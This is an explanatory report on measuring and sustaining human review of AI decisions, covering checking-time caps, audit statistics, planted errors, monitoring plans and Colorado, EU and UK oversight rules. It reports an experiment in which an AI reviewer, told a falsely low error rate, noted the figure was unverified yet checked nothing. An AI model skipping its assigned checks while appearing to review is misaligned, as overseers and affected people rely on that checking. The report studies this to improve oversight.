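A cap on volume protects checking time when hiring is impossible. US federal rules already set one for people who examine cervical smears for signs of cancer: each person may screen at most 100 slides in a working day of at least eight hours. Some laboratories use a device that selects the parts of a slide to look at. In a 2016 presentation, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) counts a slide as half if the person looks only at the selected parts, as one if she examines the whole slide by hand, and as one and a half if she does both. At the cap, an eight-hour day allows an average of 2.4, 4.8 and 7.2 minutes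 per slide, respectively.

A machine changes the work in each case, so a simple count of cases is a poor measure of workload, and the rule accounts for this. Some evidence also supports the rule. In a 2012 presentation, the CETC, a cytology group, cites a study by Elsheikh and colleagues in which accuracy fell significantly when people screened more than 100 slides a day with an imaging system. The CETC also wanted regulators to be able to change the limits quickly when new evidence appears, which matters even more for software that changes every few months.

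A cap makes some people wait. If a clinic stops after 1,800 messages on a day when 2,700 arrive, 900 patients wait until the next day, and some of them may have written about chest pain. A cap should therefore come with a quick way to find urgent cases, and the evaluator has to count the harm from delay along with the errors.

### Letting the AI decide alone

If reviewers still introduce more errors than they correct, removing the review would lower the error count. In the sample results, this may be true at 14 seconds, where the joint error rate was 5.4% and the AI's own was 5%. Review can also add errors in part of the caseload. When the riskiest sixth of cases contains half of Model B's errors, the model is wrong in only 3% of the others. To correct more errors than they introduce in those other cases, reviewers would have to be more than 32 times as likely to change a wrong output as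 a correct one, and at ten seconds they are only ten times as likely. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* likewise concludes that the best policy is to automate the cases where the AI is confident.

Breast screening provides some of the best evidence that an AI can replace readers. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in the ScreenTrustCAD study, the AI alone found 98% as many cancers as two radiologists, with an interval from 93% to 104%. But images that the AI flagged went to a conference, where people helped decide whom to call back, so the AI acted alone only when it cleared a woman.

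There are serious arguments for keeping a human reviewer even when the AI makes fewer errors. An AI can make the same mistake in thousands of similar cases, whereas different people tend to make different mistakes. A reviewer may notice what the AI always overlooks, but only if she has information it lacks, such as what she learned from talking to the patient. Kong and colleagues show that when people and the AI rely largely on the same information, those who treat the AI's agreement as independent confirmation count that information twice. They can then become less accurate as the AI improves.

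People can also limit the damage when conditions change, such as when a new kind of scanner or a faulty update suddenly makes an accurate AI unreliable. In the experiment with heart sounds, the AI's accuracy fell to 0%, but the physicians still got 58% right, so their review prevented more than half of the errors. They were much worse at noticing that the AI had failed. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed to detect malfunctions because they can monitor many cases at once. If that monitoring works, an organisation can stop a failing AI without having a person check every output, but if there is no such monitoring, there is a strong case for keeping the review.

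Someone should answer for a decision that harms a person, but a reviewer who had ten seconds can't fairly answer for an error that takes a minute to find. Agudo and colleagues describe RisCanvi, a system that estimates whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials disagree with it in only 3.2% of cases, although only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high risk go on to reoffend. These figures raise doubts about how much the officials add, though they don't prove the ratings wrong, since a high risk can be well below 50%. An organisation can itself accept responsibility for an automated decision. Where the law requires a person to decide, the organisation has to keep the review and give the reviewer enough time.

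People also want to be able to appeal to another person. An appeal can serve them better than a hurried check of every case, because the person hearing it can spend half an hour on the few decisions that someone disputes. This works for a refused insurance claim, where the applicant knows about the refusal and the insurer can still pay. It fails for a patient who is wrongly told that her symptoms are harmless, since she has no reason to complain until she gets worse. Errors that the affected person can't see, or that nobody can reverse, are the strongest reason to keep a person involved in the decision.

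An organisation that does remove review should begin with cases in which errors are rare, visible and easy to correct. It should have people check a random sample of these cases, with ample time, to confirm that the AI's error rate is as low as the test suggested. It also has to plan for when the AI fails. In the invented service, for example, the four reviewers working at their pace before the AI, two minutes per case, could handle only 720 of the 1,800 cases that come in on an ordinary day.

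## How to keep the result true after launch and prove that review is real

A test at working speed gives the joint error rate for one version of the AI, one group of reviewers and one workload. All three change after launch, often without anyone deciding that the test no longer applies. The organisation therefore has to keep measuring in live service to notice when the result is out of date. It may also need these measurements to show a regulator that people really checked the cases.

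### Why a test result expires

A rising caseload can undo a good result even if the software stays the same. In the invented service, four reviewers handle 1,800 cases a day and have an average of 33 seconds to check each one. If the caseload rises to 2,200, they have 24 seconds. The caseload has grown by 22%, but checking time per case has fallen by more than a quarter, because opening and filing each case still takes 15 seconds.

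A new version of the AI can make fewer errors and still raise the joint error rate, as switching from Model A to Model B would at ten seconds per case. The contract should require the supplier to announce each new version in advance and to keep the old one running until the organisation has tested the new one. The organisation can run both versions on the same stored cases to see which outputs differ. Experts can then grade how easy the new version's errors are to spot. If these errors are harder to spot than the old version's, the organisation needs a full retest, even if there are fewer of them.

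Reviewers' trust can also grow until they stop checking. Lijo produced this effect on purpose in the experiment described earlier by telling the reviewer, an AI model, that the error rate was lower than it was. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours. By that count, the reviewer saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost an average of 135 minutes to missed errors.

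The reviewer could still recognise errors. It corrected the wrong figure in all 20 reviews where it looked up a line that exposed it. All 16 errors that got through came from reviews where it never looked at such a line. In 26 of the 40 reviews that came with a warning about the stated error rate, the model noted that the figure was unverified and then checked nothing. If people behave similarly, the share of cases where reviewers open the record will give an earlier warning than anything they say about their trust in the AI.

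Lijo also uses his mathematical model of checking to calculate how much time reviewers lose when they misjudge the AI's error rate. A reviewer who thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are loses almost five times as much time as one who thinks they are ten times more common. An organisation that is unsure of the AI's current error rate should therefore give its reviewers the higher estimate.

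Staff turnover changes the result too. The people who leave may be the ones who know where the AI tends to go wrong or how to do the work without it. New reviewers should check a set of test cases at working speed before their decisions count, and the organisation should repeat the full test once a large part of the team has changed.

### A monitoring plan

The table shows a plan for the invented service. The expected values come mainly from the sample test results at 26 seconds.

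| Measure | Expected | Act when | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median checking time, weekly | 25 s | Under 20 s | Cap the volume or add staff |
| Median in the busiest tenth of cases, weekly | 20 s, with temporary help | Under 14 s | Call in more help or postpone cases that can wait |
| 10th percentile of checking time, weekly | 9 s | Under 5 s | Look for batch approvals and unopened records |
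| Override rate, weekly | 5.7% | Under 4.5% or over 7% | Run an extra blind review |
| Wrong decisions found by blind second review, monthly | 14 in 400 cases | 22 or more | Find out whether the AI or the checking got worse |
| Planted errors caught, quarterly | 72 of 100 | 63 or fewer | Find the cause and retest at working speed |

The 20-second limit for the median comes from the test. The joint error rate was 3.5% at 26 seconds and 5.4% at 14 seconds, so it would be roughly 4.4% at 20 seconds. That is slightly below the AI's own 5% error rate, the point at which review stops reducing errors. An organisation that copied the 20-second limit without running its own test would have no reason to think it suited its cases.

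The override rate is the share of all outputs that reviewers change. With about 9,000 cases a week, chance moves it by only about half a percentage point, so almost any drift will be statistically significant. The organisation has to decide how large a change matters.

In a blind second review, an experienced colleague decides a random sample of cases with ample time, without seeing the AI's output or the first reviewer's decision. A third person should settle each disagreement, because the first reviewer may have been right. The physicians who rated Penda's records often disagreed with one another. Comparing the settled answers with the AI's stored outputs gives separate figures for the AI's error rate, the catch rate and the false override rate. If the AI's error rate has risen, for example from 5% to 8%, the organisation should start with the supplier. If it hasn't changed, the organisation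 should look at the workload and at how reviewers check the AI's output.

Reviewing a monthly sample of 400 cases takes about 13 hours at two minutes per case and detects only large changes. If the joint error rate stays at 3.5%, the sample will reach the limit of 22 errors by chance about once in three years. If the rate rises to 5.4%, the sample has only an even chance of reaching the limit in any one month. Combining two months, with a limit of 38 errors in 800 cases, raises that chance to about 80%. The sample is also too small to track the catch rate, which is the reason for adding planted errors. The 400 cases contain only about 20 AI errors, and if reviewers caught 14 of them, the true catch rate could be anywhere from 46% to 88%.

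Each limit needs a named person who can act on it the same day. If a team leader sees checking time fall below 14 seconds but has to wait for the next monthly meeting before she can postpone any cases, she can't protect the people who write in that afternoon.

### Why a low override rate proves little

Managers often watch the override rate because the software records it automatically. A low rate can mean that the AI is so good that reviewers rarely need to change anything, or that they have stopped checking. Here are two invented services with almost the same rate:

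| | Good AI, attentive reviewers | Weaker AI, inattentive reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| AI's error rate | 0.5% | 5% |
| Catch rate | 90% | 10% |
| False override rate | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Override rate | 0.95% | 0.98% |
| Joint error rate | 0.5% | 5.0% |

The second service makes about nine times as many wrong decisions as the first. The override rate is p·d + (1 − p)·f, so you can't work out p, d and f from the rate alone. Officials in Catalonia disagreed with the prison risk tool in 3.2% of cases, which could fit either column. A change in the rate is more informative. If it halves while the AI, the cases and the staff stay the same, reviewers are probably checking less.

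Setting a target for overrides would make matters worse. Reviewers who have to change 5% of outputs can always find something to change, and if the AI is right 99.5% of the time, most of those changes would introduce errors.

### What clean audits can show

An organisation that wants to stop reviewing some of its cases needs evidence that the AI rarely gets them wrong. It can have experts audit a random sample of the AI's outputs, with ample time and before anyone has corrected them. If the AI's true error rate is q, the chance that n independent audits find no errors is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for q gives

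q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20 (2.996), rounded up. So 300 clean audits support the claim that the error rate is below 1% with 95% confidence, because an AI with an error rate of 1% or more would pass all 300 at most about 5% of the time.

If the audits do find errors, the organisation needs more of them to support the same claim:

| Errors found | Upper limit on the error rate | Audits needed for "below 1%" |
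|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 299 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 473 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 628 |

The organisation has to fix the number of audits before it starts. If it restarts the count after every error, it will eventually reach 300 clean audits in a row, whatever the AI's error rate. At a true error rate of 1%, this takes about 1,900 audits on average. A good AI can also fail, since one with an error rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 audits without an error. A service that expects a rate just under its limit should therefore plan a larger sample and allow for a few errors.

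The formula assumes that auditors notice every error. If they notice only 80%, the service needs 375 clean audits instead of 300. The formula also assumes that the audits are independent. Auditing 300 nearly identical requests for repeat prescriptions reveals little about errors in other messages. Even an error rate that is truly below 1% may be too high, because a service with 1,800 cases a day could still make up to 18 errors daily, and the audits don't show how serious those would be.

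Lijo combines this arithmetic with a rule for when checking is worth the time. Let κ be the average number of minutes it takes to find an error that is there, R the minutes needed to repair it and c the minutes it costs if the reviewer misses it. The first minute of checking finds an error with a chance of roughly q/κ and then saves c − R minutes. Checking therefore pays only if q is higher than

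κ/(c − R)

The times used earlier, including ten hours for a missed error, give a threshold of 0.85%. Under Lijo's rule, review may stop only when audits have shown that the error rate is below this threshold, which here takes 352 audits that find no errors on the same kind of task.

The rule is useful because it makes the organisation put a figure on the harm from a missed error, but it soon becomes very demanding when errors are dangerous. If a missed error is counted as 100 hours lost instead of ten, the threshold falls to 0.083% and the service needs about 3,600 clean audits. A death can't sensibly be measured in minutes, so the rule suits decisions about invoices better than decisions about chest pain.

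Lijo's own experiment shows how the rule works and how easily one can overstate the evidence. The AI model that drafted the briefs made no errors of its own in 140 briefs, which puts an upper bound of 2.1% on its error rate. At the costs Lijo had set, checking every line was worthwhile only if the error rate exceeded 4.5%, and 67 audits without an error are enough to certify that it doesn't. By this rule the review was unnecessary. Drafting with a cheaper model and then reviewing also cost 2.2 times as much as having a stronger model do the whole job. But as Lijo acknowledges, the 140 briefs drew on only 20 sets of company filings. If briefs from the same filings always succeed or fail together, the 140 briefs count as only 20 audits, and the upper bound rises to about 14%.

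The count applies to one version of the AI and one mix of cases. If either changes, the organisation has to restart the count and may have to bring the review back in the meantime.

### Planting errors in live work

Planted errors show whether reviewers catch mistakes during routine work rather than in a scheduled test. Airport security software already does something similar by adding pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags. As soon as the screener has made her decision, the software tells her that the weapon was not real.

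The main danger is that a planted error takes effect. Changing the AI's output on a waiting patient's case is risky, because one software fault could send the wrong dose to a pharmacy. It is safer to add a closed case with a known answer to the queue and change its details so that it looks current. By default, the software should block everything that would normally follow the decision, including messages, orders and bills, so that a fault stops the case instead of releasing it. Planting should pause when the backlog is long, since each planted case takes time from a real one. These pauses leave the busiest hours unmeasured, so the evaluator still needs the simulated test for them.

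Reviewers should know that some cases are planted, but not which ones. Individual consent is weak protection, because an employee may not feel free to refuse her employer. Managers should agree on the rules with staff or their union beforehand, including who sees the results and that nobody will use them for discipline. Right after deciding a planted case, each reviewer should learn that it was planted and what was wrong with it, which also trains her.

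Planting errors affects trust mainly when real errors are rare. In the invented service, the AI gets over 5,000 of more than 110,000 cases wrong each quarter, so 100 planted errors barely change what reviewers see. If the AI were wrong in only 0.05% of cases, the same 100 would nearly triple the number of errors, which could raise the catch rate through the prevalence effect described earlier. The rate might then fall if the planting stopped, so a service that relies on the higher rate has to keep planting errors.

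The catch rate also depends on which errors the evaluator plants. With one to nine lookups, Lijo's AI reviewer caught 89% of the errors that used another company's figure, which left a telltale duplicate in the brief. It caught 44 to 67% of the other kinds. He warns that planted errors can make detection look better than it is, but he could not check this because the drafts contained no natural errors. A service can compare its catch rate on planted errors with the rate from its blind second reviews. If reviewers catch a much larger share of the planted errors, the evaluator should replace those errors with the AI's own recent mistakes.

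### What Colorado counts as evidence

In Colorado, the time a reviewer has will count as evidence. The state's law on automated decisions takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. It applies to AI that "materially influences" important decisions about people. The law covers lending, housing, education, employment, health care, insurance and essential public services (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026).

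Colorado's attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November 2026. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes the adopted text. If an AI produces a score, ranking or recommendation about a person and someone reviews it before or during the decision, the rules presume that the AI's output influenced the outcome. The organisation can rebut this with evidence that the decision maker independently reviewed substantial other information, had the authority and expertise to do so, and "had the time reasonably necessary". The time requirement seems to have been added late, because neither of the two alternative drafts published in August in the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) listed it.

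In one example from the rules, a hiring manager interviews candidates, reads their work samples and also sees their AI scores. She can probably rebut the presumption if she has evidence of that review, but she can't if she simply hires the top name on the AI's list. A doctor who denied insurance claims in bulk, as in the disputed report about Cigna, would have no independent review to cite and would have spent hardly any time on them.

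Business groups objected to an October draft that presumed an AI had influenced a decision if the decision was consistent with its output. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, argued for the US Chamber of Commerce that this confuses correlation with causation, because a trained reviewer may reach the same conclusion on independent grounds. He is right that agreement doesn't prove influence, since careful reviewers agree with a good AI nearly all the time. But it doesn't prove independence either, so it is reasonable to expect the organisation, which controls the records, to provide other evidence. One of the August drafts suggested a particularly clear kind of evidence, a judgement that the decision maker recorded before the AI's output was available.

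The adopted rules also accept evidence that the organisation decided against the AI's output. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the reviewer may have overturned a correct output. Organisations that collect such decisions for their files may end up with more false overrides.

Rebutting the presumption takes a decision outside the law's main duties, but it doesn't show that the decision was right or fair. Where the law applies, people who receive an unfavourable decision can ask for a human review to the extent commercially reasonable. Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision Making Technology* explains that the reviewer must be trained, have the authority to override the decision, consider the primary evidence and not default to the AI's output. According to Staney, the organisation has 45 days to finish the review and may not use AI to assist with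 it. This is the slower review on appeal discussed in the previous section, and it doesn't show how well the first reviewer checked.

The law may not cover the drafts in a doctor's inbox, because it excludes some tools used solely to draft or summarise information for human review. Enforcement is also uncertain. The National Law Review reports that a federal court suspended enforcement of the state's earlier AI law in April 2026, in a case brought by the AI company xAI. Staney writes that enforcement remains on hold until two weeks after the judge rules, and that the adopted rules are not yet final. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and organisations have 60 days to correct a violation.

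Employers must keep compliance records for at least three years. *Colorado's New AI Law* (Venable, 2026) notes that these may include the AI's version numbers and change logs. An organisation that also records checking times and test results will have better evidence of real review, though some of it may count against the organisation. In the sample results, reviewers caught 86% of the AI's errors with ample time and 72% at 26 seconds. A regulator could conclude that 26 seconds was less than the time reasonably necessary.

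The quoted rules set no minimum time and no maximum error rate. An employer could prove that each recruiter had four minutes per candidate without knowing whether any of them had ever caught a mistake. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) advised developers to include monitoring methods in their instructions, but it described monitoring the AI's outputs rather than how often people catch its errors.

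### Human oversight in the EU and the UK

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

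These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Neither article mentions the time available for each decision, although a regulator could argue that "support" includes it. The duty on automation bias concerns awareness, which may not be enough. The students in Lyell and colleagues' experiment knew the alerts could be wrong and still followed most of the wrong ones. Article 15 requires suppliers to declare how accurate the system is, but these articles don't require anyone to measure the joint error rate. A hospital could therefore have a well-designed override button, trained staff and a declared accuracy of 95% without knowing how many errors reach its patients.

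UK data protection law gives people extra safeguards, including the right to contest the result, when software makes a significant decision about them without meaningful human involvement. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, says in its *Guidance on AI and Data Protection* that reviewers must take an active part, weigh the AI's recommendation along with other relevant information, and have the authority and competence to go against it. If they routinely agree with the AI and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output, the decisions may count as solely automated.

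Under this test, frequent agreement is a reason to look for evidence of checking, which fits the arithmetic of the override rate. However, the guidance sets no minimum share of the AI's errors that a reviewer must catch for human involvement to count as meaningful. A reviewer who opens every record, reads it and writes down her reasons would probably satisfy the regulator, even if she missed as many of the AI's errors as most of the doctors in Biro and colleagues' study.
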